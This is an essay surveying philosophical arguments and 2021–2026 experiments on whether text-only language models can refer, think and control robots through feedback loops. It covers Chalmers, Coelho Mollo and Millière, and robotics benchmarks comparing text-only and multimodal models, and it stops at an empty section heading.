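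Philosophers who study how brains represent things largely agree that an internal state must meet two conditions to represent something. It must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and it must have a history that gives it a function, so that it can be wrong. For example, some brain cells respond to edges in what a person sees, and evolution kept them because they do. When such a cell fires with no edge present, its signal is wrong. Smoke can't be wrong about fire, because nothing selected it to signal fire.

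Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model trained only on text can have both ingredients:

- Information: what people write depends on what they see and do, so text carries information about the world at second hand. People learn a lot this way too. Hardly anyone has come across enriched uranium, yet we manage to talk about it.
- History: after the basic training, developers have people rank a model's answers, and truthfulness is one of the criteria. Further training adjusts the model towards the answers people rank highly. States inside the model that help it produce true answers survive because they track how things are.

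One weak point is that the people ranking the answers reward those they *believe* to be true, so a false answer that every rater believes does as well as a true one. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have the function of representing something accurately and still often fail at it, like a nervous animal that keeps reacting to predators that aren't there. But it is unclear whether this training gives the model the function of being right or of being convincing.

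They conclude that sight and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. To make this plausible, they imagine a brain implant that records everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do throughout their lives. A network trained to predict these recordings would connect the word "football" with the look of a pitch and the feel of a kick. Like a language model, it would still have learned only from records of other people's contact with the world. But the recordings could contain far more information than text, and they expect the network trained on them to be more capable.

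They apply the same reasoning to SayCan, a Google system in which the text-only model PaLM chose a robot's next skill. PaLM's training never depended on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot could not help PaLM's words refer to anything. Searle would agree that the robot adds nothing, though for different reasons.

In a blog post on the final (2026) version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière take a different view of vision-language-action models such as Google's Gemini Robotics. These models learn from camera images, body positions and movements together, so some of their internal states are kept during training because they help the robot succeed.

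Wojciech Kryszak, a reader who replied to the post, objected that the internal states of any simple feedback controller also exist because they guide successful behaviour, so the controller that holds up a robot's forearm would refer to things too. This seems right, and it suggests that very simple systems can have reference in this sense. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that, since they say explicitly that such reference does not amount to understanding. Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, which appeared in May 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023, raises a broader objection, that only organisms achieve grounding, by encountering a world that matters to them. On this view, no amount of training would ground a text-only model, and presumably adding a camera wouldn't either.

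Little of this affects what a wrapped model can do. The phone app in the first example switches on the kettle when it receives "kettle on", whether or not the model's word "kettle" refers to the kettle.

### A thinker with no senses at all

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) disputes the assumption behind most of these arguments, that a being cannot think if it has never been able to sense anything. He starts from the 11th-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created fully formed and floating in space, seeing nothing, his limbs spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still be certain that he existed. Chalmers removes the remaining senses, and even the ability to form mental images, and calls the result a pure thinker. No human has ever been one, and a baby born without any senses would probably never learn to think. But Chalmers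 sees no contradiction in a machine that thinks without ever having had senses.

Such a thinker could at least do arithmetic. It could think about itself, causes, laws and truth, and speculate that something outside it was causing its thoughts. Chalmers considers several theories that might rule this out, such as the theory that the body partly makes up all thinking. In each case he finds the claim that *some* thinking depends on the body or senses much better supported than the claim that all of it does. Most psychologists accept, for instance, that people's concept of red draws on seeing, but the evidence suggests that their concept of the number two does not.

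Language adds a great deal. A pure thinker that could also read and write might learn about Barack Obama the way most people do, from reports, and could then think about him. It would still have gaps:

| What the thinker lacks | What it could have instead |
| --- | --- |
| A full concept of red, loud or painful | The word, used correctly, and the place of red among the other colours |
| A full concept of walking or dancing | A theory of the movements |
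| Knowing how to ride a bicycle | Knowing facts about riding one |
| "This" and "that", for things it perceives | "That person", if someone else has just mentioned the person |

A robot's tasks draw on all four rows, but this doesn't show that a body is necessary. A robot can sort red blocks using a sensor reading, without experiencing red, and a controller can supply the know-how for riding a bicycle. The last row matters most in practice. A system can't learn from reading which mug is the one in front of it, but it can find out with one look through a camera.

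Chalmers also asks whether having senses improves thinking about non-sensory subjects. He points out that the text-only version of GPT-4 and the version that accepted images did about equally well on written exams such as those of law schools. DeepSeek's result with V4-Flash in 2026 was similar, though neither typing commands nor taking a law exam is a good test of the benefits of sight.

His theoretical argument is that a powerful text-only model would do as well as a multimodal one if somebody spelled out every picture for it in text, because both would have the same information. That is plausible in principle, but the text would be very long. Even at the reduced size that DeepSeek's service uses, a picture consists of about 1.92 million numbers, since each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. Spelling them out would take at least 5,000 times as many tokens as DeepSeek's image encoder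 produces, and would exceed GLM-5.4's context limit of a million tokens. The encoder's output is much shorter because it discards a lot of detail, but it learned from images which detail to keep.

Chalmers is careful not to claim that present language models think. He claims only that the lack of senses would not stop them.

### What models pick up from text

Some of these questions have been testable for several years. Most of the experiments used models that are now old, so their failures are weak evidence about current models, but their successes still show that text was enough.

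Red looks closer to orange than to green, and such similarities can be measured. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues took the vectors for colour words from models trained only on text and compared the distances between them with distances in CIELAB, a coordinate system designed to place similar-looking colours close together. The two sets of distances matched to a significant degree, better for warm colours than for cool ones.

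In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a model could connect such a structure to something outside language. They gave GPT-3 a few colour names with the amounts of red, green and blue in each, such as "red" with 255, 0 and 0, and asked it for the numbers of colours that were not among the examples. It did well. They did the same for directions, using small worlds drawn in text like this one, where the answer would be "right":

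```
0 0 0 0
0 0 0 1
0 0 0 0
```

Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 a few words matched to positions, and it could then name other positions, even in worlds they had rotated. It could not have memorised the rotated answers, because the words no longer had their ordinary meanings. Smaller models did not manage this.

Language models also encode information about place and time. A 2021 study by Bastien Liétard and colleagues found that several models encoded the coordinates of cities, and which countries share a border, better than chance, and that larger models did better. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested Meta's text-only Llama 2 models with a linear probe, a simple formula that estimated latitude and longitude from a model's internal vectors for place names. They fitted the probe on some names and tested it on others. For places around the world, the probe on the largest model accounted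 for about 90% of the variation in position. They could also estimate when historical figures died by fitting a probe to the vectors for their names.

Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that a matching structure is not the same as reference. For example, someone with a table of the distances between fifty cities they can't identify can draw an accurate map, but they can't tell which way is north, whether the map is a mirror image, or which country it shows. If they then learn where three of the cities are, they can place the other 47. Text seems to give models something like the table of distances, and Patel and Pavlick's few examples played the role of the three known cities. This is encouraging for the thesis about feedback loops, because it suggests that a model that has read a great deal may need only a little contact with a situation to make use of what it has read.

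In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 people who were born blind, and two groups of sighted people, to order animals by size and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed, except about colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so blind people should have known it best if they had learned what animals look like mainly by remembering descriptions. Instead, they seem to have inferred an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was. If you know that an animal is a bird, for example, you can infer much about its shape but little about its colour.

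A language model has read far more descriptions of animals than anyone has heard, so it may not share this weakness. The blind participants could also touch things, so they are an imperfect model for a machine that has only text. The same is true of Helen Keller, Turing's example.

The clearest evidence of a gap comes from a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, in which Qihui Xu and colleagues had language models rate about 4,400 words and compared the results with ratings thousands of people had given for earlier studies. Some ratings had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. Others measured how strongly people experience the thing by seeing, hearing or smelling it, or by moving a particular part of the body. A rose, for example, should score high for smell and low for the legs. The models agreed with people most on the features unrelated to the senses,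 less on the sensory ones and least on those involving movement. Models also trained on images agreed more closely with people on the visual features.

The models date from 2022 and 2023, so their levels of agreement with people are out of date, but the order of those levels is what we would expect if text records opinions and relations well, sights less well, and movements hardly at all. But the task measures knowledge of how people experience things, and a system could predict the path of a thrown ball perfectly while being wrong about how much people feel the throw in their arms. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the models lack human-like concepts than that they lack physical competence.

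### Whether the body has to come first

Some researchers accept that a model can learn much from text but think it is the wrong place to start. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this case in *Intelligence without representation* (1991), arguing that movement and perception took up most of evolutionary history, and that reasoning came late and was easy by comparison. He built robots that walked like insects and had no central description of the world. Layers of simple behaviours, such as stepping over an obstacle, linked sensors directly to legs, and the robots took new sensor readings whenever they needed information about their surroundings.

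Ng's letter gives rough dates that fit this argument. Mammals have existed for about 200 million years and speech for about 100,000, which is 0.05% of that time. But Ng draws the opposite conclusion, that evolution's path need not be the most efficient one for engineers. So far, engineers have built machines that use language fluently but not robots with reliable hands. Brooks was right that keeping a body upright takes fast reactions and very little description, so language models that direct robots usually leave balance to a separate controller.

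Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position*, cite a 1963 experiment in support of learning by acting. Two kittens were linked by a carousel that one could move while the other could only ride along. Both saw the same things, but only the kitten that controlled the movement developed normal vision. The experiment is strong evidence that watching is not enough for a young cat to develop normal vision. It is much less clear how far this applies to an artificial network, which has no critical period of growth, and the experiment tested vision, not reasoning. Paolo and colleagues also think language models could be one component of an agent that then learns by interacting with the world.

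Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue more specifically against text, because a sentence is one person's interpretation of a situation. "A room with toys on the floor" already suggests a mess, and a neutral description of every toy would be unusable. "Pork belly can be eaten" leaves out that it should be cooked first and that some religions forbid it. They also argue that a planner must consider the robot's height and how much weight the floor can bear to find a feasible route.

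Their best example is the question "Can I eat this banana?" The answer may depend on who owns it, whether dinner has started and whether it is made of wax. Even if only ripeness matters, they say, any explanation comes down to other people having eaten bananas of that shade without harm. That is true, but most of what anyone knows about food comes from other people, and a text-only model has access to their reports. It doesn't have this banana's shade, but a camera and some software can measure that, and the model can do the rest. The example shows that the model needs an observation, which is a weaker requirement than having lived in a body.

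Tan and Jaiswal also argue that recognizing general intelligence depends on what persuades people, because no test for it is generally accepted. They expect that most careful researchers would remain unconvinced until an AI system had successfully controlled a robot under unsupervised conditions in the real world for a long time. They may be right about that, but a demonstration can be the most convincing sign of an ability without producing it, just as a driving test does not teach anyone to drive. Their definition of embodiment also includes sensing and acting in a *virtual* environment, and a model that edits files and reads the error messages comes close to meeting it.

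*AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), an essay in The Gradient by Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues that any complete definition of AGI must include physical problems such as repairing a car or untying a knot, and that manipulating symbols cannot solve them. A person can play Othello entirely with pen and paper but cannot sweep a floor that way.

Researchers trained a small network only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and could then read the position of the pieces from its internal state. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as evidence that predicting text can produce a model of what the text is about. Spiegel replies that the moves fully determine the position, but descriptions may not fully determine the physical world. A later analysis also found that the network used unreliable shortcuts. For example, it treated square B4 as empty if the move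 B4 didn't come before A4 in the list, which is wrong whenever somebody plays B4 after A4.

Spiegel suspects that language models work this way throughout. People know that "The fridge is in the apple" is absurd because they know the sizes of both. A model could reject the sentence using something like a grammar rule that lets "the apple" come before "is in the fridge" but forbids the reverse. With enough text, it could learn such a rule for every case.

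The number of rules is a problem for this account. With 10,000 nouns, "is in" alone would need rules for 100 million ordered pairs. Storing a rough size for each noun takes only 10,000 numbers and also works for pairs that nobody has written about. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2022 study that found a scale from small to big in word vectors learned from text. Models probably use plenty of shortcuts too, but training that rewards prediction will often favour storing the size, and a system that has stored the sizes of things is no longer relying on grammar.

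The claim about symbols is also too broad. Every digital controller takes in numbers and puts out numbers, including the networks trained on robot data that beat GPT-6 Astra at inserting test tubes. Those networks do handle objects, so symbols can't be the obstacle in themselves. Spiegel's argument is much stronger as a claim that text may not contain enough of the right numbers, such as how hard a sponge pushes back. Xu and colleagues' results on movement support that version.

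Spiegel also objects to adding the missing senses afterwards. Developers usually train separate networks for text and images and then join them, which Spiegel thinks splits up concepts that belong together. An image of a chair and the word "chair" would have meanings that only partly agree. Spiegel would prefer one perception system for text and images, and one action system for writing and handling objects, so that the different abilities grow out of interaction. Spiegel is certain that joining separate networks will not produce human-level AGI in the near term.

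Several findings suggest that senses can be added to a text-only model later. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a comparison of 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images. A simple linear formula could convert vectors between the two kinds of model, and the match was closer for larger models. In another study, a language model could often caption images accurately with only a linear formula connecting it to an image network. Chalmers reports similar findings for action, where brief further training adapted a text model's representations for use with a body.

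RT-2, the Google DeepMind system that wrote its movements as numbers, also learned from the web before it was trained to control a robot. That knowledge carried over to the robot, but RT-2 still made only the kinds of movements found in its robot recordings.

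## Are today's limits ones of capability or of modality?

According to Claim C, today's failures come from weak models, and better models with the same inputs would overcome them. A single failure isn't enough to test this, because when a gripper misses a mug, the miss looks the same whether the system needs a better model or a depth sensor.

Experiments can separate capability limits from modality limits by changing one thing at a time. If one model fails and another succeeds with the same robot, task and inputs, the inputs were sufficient and the first model had a capability limit. If the same model succeeds more often when it also gets a depth reading, either it needed the reading or it wasn't good enough to work out the depth from the inputs it already had. This makes modality limits harder to prove. A modality limit is certain only when two situations produce identical inputs but call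 for different actions, as with the unlabelled jars of sugar and salt, and the model has no way of finding out more.

### Both halves of the test

*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple, 2026) tests both halves on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tabletop tasks. The model writes Python code that moves a gripper through a series of timed positions, and it can look at the result before writing more. The wrapper contains no ready-made functions for grasping or placing, and the simulator pauses while the model thinks.

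On RoboLab-120, with the wrapper and inputs fixed, success across 13 models ranged from 12.8% for a small open-weight Qwen model to 85.6% for Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 35.2% of the time and Opus 5.5 82.8%. On RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra succeeded about 25 times as often as GPT-5.5 with the same commands. Gemini 4 Argon has little room to improve on RoboLab-120, since Bagherieh and colleagues traced 121 of its 173 failures to the benchmark, such as fruit too wide for the gripper. On real arms, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts at 12 tasks, while two leading policies trained on robot data succeeded in 49 and 30. Opus 5.5 was slow, averaging 280 seconds per success, including 211 seconds of reasoning.

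The researchers then removed inputs from Opus 5.5 one at a time:

| What Opus 5.5 received | Success | Model calls per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images, depth, camera calibration and software that separates the objects | 82.8% | 34.8 |
| The same without the object software | 81.9% | 38.7 |
| Images and calibration | 81.1% | 46.3 |
| Images only | 75.8% | 53.5 |
| Written descriptions of the images | 36.8% | |

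Calibration means knowing where a camera is and how its lens bends light, so that a pixel can be converted into a direction in space. Opus 5.5 was not given the calibration and worked it out itself. In one attempt it moved the gripper to several known positions, took a picture from the wrist camera at each, matched features across the pictures and solved for the camera's properties. The first solution wrongly put the camera 2.8 metres up the gripper's axis. The model traced the error to a lack of tilted views, added two and solved again. The calibration took 16 of its 44 calls, all before it touched anything.

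Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, fell from 51.6% with every input to 10.7% with images only. Without the same sensor, the larger model only needed some extra time. Much of what looks like a modality limit in a weak model is therefore a capability limit that a stronger one has already overcome.

A failure can also come from the wrapper. Nvidia researchers reported that Opus 5.5 succeeded on 25.3% of attempts at 30 of the RoboLab tasks. Their wrapper prompted the model for one small movement at a time and did not let it run code. With Apple's wrapper, the same model succeeded on 84.7% of attempts at the same tasks. Someone who saw only the lower figure would probably have attributed the failures to the model or its vision.

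### What "modality" can mean

Written descriptions cut Opus 5.5's success by half, which seems bad news for text-only models. But "modality" can refer to three different things, and a text-only model differs from a multimodal one in all of them:

- the form of the input, meaning whether it reaches the network as text or through an image encoder;
- the kinds of data that developers trained the model on;
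- the amount of information in the input.

The text format alone doesn't keep a model from receiving images, because a picture's numbers can be written out as text. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, reports an experiment in which Gemini 4 Carbon, a multimodal model, lost its image-viewing tool but could still run code. It wrote programs that redrew parts of the pictures in its terminal as ASCII art. Its score fell by 4.58 points and it read 85% more input tokens. Losing the tool made no difference on GDPval, another set of professional tasks, where the important inputs were spreadsheets and machine-readable text.

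Other experiments turn text into pictures. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) gave multimodal models the same questions as text and as images of that text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.6 points lower on the images, and GPT-5.2 scored 11.7 points lower. According to *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), such losses occur mainly because models reason less when a question is presented as a picture, and a little further training on their own written reasoning removes the losses. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in a question with natural images of the things they name. Accuracy fell by 13.5 points with one replacement and by about 20 with more. Images of the written words reduced accuracy much less, so most of the loss came from recognising what was in the picture.

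### How many bits a robot needs

A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, takes up about 7.4 million bits. A 200-word description has about 1,200 characters, or 9,600 bits at 8 bits per character, and good compression would reduce that to a couple of thousand. The image can usually be compressed to a tenth of its size or less without much visible loss, but it would still hold hundreds of times as much data as the compressed description.

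Most of those bits don't matter for most jobs. To place a mug on a table one metre square, a robot needs the mug's position to the nearest millimetre, which takes 10 bits for each of two coordinates, and the handle's direction to the nearest degree, which takes another 8.5. The positions and directions of twenty mugs take fewer than 600 bits and fit in a short list.

A crumpled towel, by contrast, has too much detail for the description to carry. If the heap is 50 centimetres square, recording its height at every centimetre on a scale of 32 levels takes 2,500 numbers of 5 bits each. That is 12,500 bits, several times the description's capacity, and nobody knows in advance which fold the gripper will need. The missing bits matter when the job depends on details that are too numerous to list or that the writer had no reason to mention.

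In *RoboTeam*, Fan, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, a multimodal model, on 36 long jobs for 4 to 16 simulated robot arms, such as passing timbers along a line or building a picture from coloured cubes. The simulator kept running while the model thought.

| What GPT-6.1 Sol had | Jobs completed (of 36) |
| --- | --- |
| Exact object positions as numbers, no images | 36 |
| Camera images of 1280 by 800 pixels | 28 |
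| The same images, but no code tools | 13 |
| Images of 128 by 80 pixels | 14 |

With the positions written out, the model did better without images than with them. When it had images, it used code to measure where things were, and it completed fewer than half as many jobs without that code. Each condition ran only once, but repeated runs of some jobs differed by one or two completions. Four weaker models with the same full-size images and code tools completed at most three jobs each. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash used nearly as many tokens as GPT-6.1 Sol but completed one job. On this benchmark, both a better model and better inputs made a large difference.

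The exact positions came from the simulator. In a real kitchen, an instrument or vision program has to supply them, and its errors affect the robot's actions. In *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), models that received accurate depth readings succeeded 16.4 percentage points more often than models whose software estimated depth from a single image. But Opus 5.5's score fell by less than a point when Apple removed its depth readings, because it could compare several calibrated views.

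### Numbers, pictures and descriptions

Berman and colleagues got a similar result when they gave models extra help with seeing. Their most useful tool for the arm was a cursor, a small red X on the gripper camera's picture. The model could move it and query which object was underneath and how far away it was. With the cursor, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 16 of 50 attempts across ten kitchen tasks, up from 3 of 50 without it. A coloured depth map, which shows the distance to every point at once, had almost no effect.

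The two tools offer much the same information, but Mythos Preview could use a distance written as a number and seemingly couldn't read one from a colour. This is a capability limit that shows up in only one form of input. The compass heading fits the same pattern. It helped every model configuration steer the walking robot, though a model could in principle have tracked its direction by adding up its own turns.

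Results are less consistent in tests that replace images with descriptions. In the test by Berman and colleagues, descriptions helped older Claude models and slightly hurt newer ones. In Apple's test, they halved the success rate of Opus 5.5. According to Bagherieh and colleagues, descriptions worked better than images in *CaP-X* (2026), an earlier framework.

Differences in method probably explain much of this. Berman and colleagues used the best describer they had and scored partial progress, on tasks that models seldom completed in any condition. The descriptions in *CaP-X* covered what had changed since the last picture and whether the task was finished, which is much of what a program needs to correct itself. In Apple's test, a second copy of the same model wrote the descriptions, and they left out details such as whether the gripper was lined up with the object. The weaker models in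 that test, including Opus 4.5, almost never succeeded from descriptions. A description is therefore a reasonable substitute for sight when the model uses images poorly and the description includes the details the task requires. Opus 5.5 now gets more from the picture than a describer passes on.

### A text-only adviser for a robot that can see

The clearest robot result for a strictly text-only model in 2026 is in *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different group from the one that tested Astra on RoboDojo. A trained policy controls a simulated arm, and a language model advises the policy. The policy, Fast-WAM, receives pictures from a front camera and a wrist camera. It plans 32 small steps, carries out the first ten and plans again.

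The researchers then mimicked a badly calibrated arm by adding a fixed offset to every motion command, so the hand kept drifting to one side. In one version the offset was the same in every direction and every episode, and in the other they drew it at random for each episode. The policy succeeded 96% of the time with no offset, 9% with the constant offset and 42% with the random one.

The adviser is called after each of the first three rounds of movement and then after every fourth. It receives the user's request, some recent camera frames and a table of how the hand was told to move and how it did move. In one episode the first two rounds looked like this, with distances in centimetres and rotations in degrees:

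| Round | | Forward | Left | Up | Roll | Pitch | Yaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | commanded | −1.9 | 8.5 | −1.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| 1 | actual | −1.6 | 9.8 | −1.0 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| 2 | commanded | −5.6 | 5.7 | −5.7 | −7.0 | −2.4 | −7.9 |
| 2 | actual | −4.2 | 7.8 | −4.4 | −0.3 | 5.6 | −1.1 |

The actual value exceeded the commanded one in all twelve cases. The hand went too far left by 1.3 and then 2.1 centimetres, and it turned 6 to 8 degrees too far about every axis in both rounds. Random errors would rarely all have the same sign, so the likely cause is a steady bias. The adviser reports a direction and a rough size for each axis, and a template turns this into an instruction to push the other way.

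Before any further training, adding the instruction to the policy's task description lowered success with the random drift from 42% to 16%. The policy understood tasks such as "turn on the stove" but not directions such as "push right, slightly." The researchers therefore trained the part of the policy that produces motion on 840 practice episodes, in which the target was the policy's own plan minus the drift that the adviser had estimated. In half of the training samples, they swapped in advice about a different drift and changed the correction to match. The same picture could then require different corrections, so the policy had to read the advice to know which one to make.

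They taught the policy with advice from Claude Opus 5.5 and then tried other advisers without retraining it. One was gpt-oss-120b, a text-only open-weight model, which received the table but no pictures:

| Adviser | Images? | Constant drift | Random drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| gpt-oss-120b | no | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | yes | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | yes | 0.87 | 0.84 |
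| GPT-6 Astra | yes | 0.91 | 0.80 |

With each kind of drift, gpt-oss-120b succeeded in four fewer of its 45 episodes than Opus 5.5, a gap that could easily be chance. It also cost about a twentieth as much per call. Across ten advisers, the robot's success had a correlation of 0.96 with the accuracy of the adviser's drift estimates.

The adviser evidently didn't need vision for this job. The 24 numbers in the table, perhaps 200 bits, contain nearly everything there is to know about a steady drift. But the policy used cameras to find the orange juice and had learned to grasp from recorded demonstrations, so the result is not evidence that a text-only model could run a robot on its own. A drift is also unusually easy to put into numbers, and a few lines of ordinary code could probably estimate it from the same table.

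In *RoboThink*, the adviser also corrects misheard instructions, which is much harder to do from a table. For example, a user may want the milk when the robot has misheard and is reaching for the cream cheese. The adviser has to notice the mistake and rewrite the instruction, and the robot then retraces its movements and starts again. With Opus 5.5 as the adviser, the policy completed 96% of tasks it had misheard, compared with none without an adviser. Zhang and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b only for the drift.

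### Giving a text-only model someone else's eyes

Text-only models can also get help from a separate vision model that answers their questions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Be My Eyes*, paired DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that accepts images. The two exchanged up to five rounds of messages about an exam question that included a picture, and the small model then gave the final answer. The researchers had trained it on 12,145 such questions to be a more helpful partner. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of questions:

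| System | MMMU Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, question text only | 36.8 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone, with the picture | 39.8 | 65.1 | 27.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen as its eyes | 57.2 | 72.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o, with the picture | 56.7 | 65.6 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4o, text only, with Qwen as its eyes | 49.9 | 68.3 | 32.8 |

On MathVision, a set of math competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored higher without seeing the pictures than GPT-4o did with them, so a score on a visual test may not measure visual ability.

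The last two rows are the more useful comparison because they use the same reasoning model and differ only in its access to the picture. When GPT-4o relied on Qwen to see the images instead of seeing them itself, its score fell 6.8 points on MMMU Pro and 3.6 on MathVision but rose 2.7 on MathVista. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no comparison with a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained on images.

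In one question about a drawing of a plant, Qwen, working alone, chose the grass family. With GPT-4o as its partner, it described long, narrow leaves and a plant that seemed to grow in or near water. GPT-4o, which could not see the drawing, correctly inferred that the plant was a sedge. It had the clue about water only because Qwen happened to mention it. In other cases, the description misled GPT-4o on a question it would have answered correctly with the picture. The researchers also excluded from their training set questions that eight simulated conversations had failed to solve, typically because the picture was too complex or abstract to put into words.

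In *Vision-as-a-Tool* (2026), the text-only GLM-5.2 used vision software tools to turn pictures into web pages and 3D models, and did better than the multimodal Claude Opus 4.8 did without them. But the tools also improved the results of all four multimodal models in the study, so the comparison tests the tools more than the two models.

In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write programs for robots and compared two models with the same score on a general index of ability. The text-only model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, got object positions from depth images and software that outlines objects. On the hardest set of tasks, drawn from RoboLab, it succeeded on 23.1% of attempts, compared with 18.3% for the multimodal Gemini 3.6 Flash. On two easier sets, DeepSeek was behind by 12.1 and 6.0 percentage points. If the software missed an object, DeepSeek had no other way to find it.

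This comparison is a weaker test of whether vision matters than it appears, because Gemini 3.6 Flash opened an image in only 2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Both relied on the same software as DeepSeek. On the hardest tasks, the best and worst models were 43.6 points apart, about nine times the gap between DeepSeek and Gemini. The failures were mostly failed grasps. Where the program had recorded the width of the closed gripper, the gripper had closed on nothing in 78% of failed attempts and 18% of successful ones.

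Seeing images seems to help an agent work out what went wrong. In *ENPIRE* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to improve a program for pushing a T-shaped block into place. Codex succeeded soonest when it could see the images itself. Without sight, it could still infer useful information from the logs. Repeated calls to a separate image-describing program slowed it down.

### Better models have also seen more pictures

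Swapping the model does not cleanly separate capability from modality, because a newer model may differ in both. Opus 5.5 may reason better than Opus 4.5, but Anthropic has probably also trained it on more and better images. Berman and colleagues suggest that the gains between generations come from skills such as better vision, consistency with numbers and understanding of three dimensions. If image training accounts for most of the jump from 35.2% to 82.8% on RoboLab, the jump is evidence of a limit in training data, which is a modality limit under claim C, and a text-only model could not improve in the same way.

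Some evidence suggests that the limits are ones of capability instead. Solving for a camera's position from matched points is a geometry problem covered in textbooks. The text-only models in *RoboThink* and *SEAR* did about as well as some multimodal ones when given the right numbers. In four of *SEAR*'s five task sets, the models' ranking also matched their order on the general ability index. None of this isolates the effect of training on images. DeepSeek's experiment with V4-Flash came closer, since it added sight to an existing text-only model, but the company reported the effect on typing commands rather than on robot tasks. Running both versions on the same robot tasks, with object positions supplied as text, would be a much better test.

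Motor skill raises a different problem, because much of it, like how hard to squeeze a ripe peach, may not be in any text. A model can sometimes do without this knowledge. In one of Apple's simulated tasks, a heavy drill kept slipping out of the gripper. The model could not grip harder, so it closed the fingers around the handle just below the drill's head, and the head then rested on them. Pick-and-place tasks often allow solutions like this, which need only geometry.

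GPT-6 Astra never unscrewed a bottle cap, but this may not have been a capability limit, because its arms had no force sensors and it could not control how hard the gripper squeezed. The full test has not been run yet. If Astra succeeds once someone adds a force reading and a grip setting, both of which are just numbers, then it lacked an input and an output. If a later model succeeds with the same arms and cameras, Astra's failure was a capability limit.

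## Does the model itself have to learn from the loop?

Suppose GPT-6 Astra uses a force reading and a grip setting to get the bottle cap off on its fortieth attempt. Unless something stores what worked, its next attempt will be no better than its first.

Developers normally fix a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before anyone uses the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual cycle, in which a company collects feedback, trains a new version, tests it and releases it. While people are using the model, it isn't learning. A feedback loop can still store results in several places:

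| Where the result goes | Example | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's current input | "The left jar holds salt" | Until the run ends or the wrapper cuts the text |
| A file of notes | "The gripper stops short, so ask for half as far again" | Until someone deletes it |
| A program | The numbers 40 and 10 in the controller for the pole | Until someone changes it |
| Another network's weights | A walking controller that the model has trained | Until further training changes it |
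| The model's own weights | Better predictions of how the gripper will move | Until further training changes them |

In-context learning is improvement that comes only from the current input. "Continual learning" usually means that a system keeps what it learns while it works, and many people think this requires changing the model's weights.

### Is a retrained model still text-only?

A company can retrain a text-only model on its own typed commands and the error messages they produced. The retrained model is still text-only, since everything it trained on was text.

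Robot records are a harder case. A log of how hard a gripper squeezed each peach, and which peaches bruised, is also text, and a model could train on it without an image encoder. But the numbers come from a sensor, and nobody had written them down before. If the model learns to hold a peach from the log, its earlier failures came from a modality limit, because fixing them required another kind of training data.

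Zhang and colleagues, who tested Astra on RoboDojo, make a similar distinction. They classify a model trained to turn robot observations into actions as a vision-language-action model, and they did not change the weights of their own models. The version of the thesis that requires a model trained on no robot data also rules out this retraining.

A looser version of the thesis would let the loop supply training data as well as observations. This is much easier to believe, because the model can then learn from the robot whatever the text left out. But accepting this version means accepting that text alone was not enough.

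### The case for experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably not better than people at most of the important ones. Their main example of learning from experience instead is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs, then produced 100 million more by trying out proofs on software that checks them.

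Silver and Sutton also object to how developers usually reward language models. For example, a person judges the model's cake recipe before anyone has baked the cake, so the model gets no credit if the recipe is better than it looks. They would prefer a "grounded" reward, which measures what happened, such as whether the person who ate the cake liked it.

Silver and Sutton write that a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People needed experiments to get from one set of ideas to the next. Silver and Sutton accept Schuurmans's result that a language model writing into its own input can run any algorithm, but running algorithms doesn't connect it to the world.

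This is a strong argument for giving a model access to experiments but a weaker one for changing its weights, since a model with fixed weights could read the results and write a better theory in a file. Silver and Sutton's definition allows for this. They say in a footnote that a system can learn by trial and error through any means, including changes to its weights and adaptation within its current input. They object more to how little carries over from one conversation to the next. They want agents whose experience continues for months or years, such as a health assistant that follows someone's sleep and exercise and adjusts its advice.

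### Sutton and Patel

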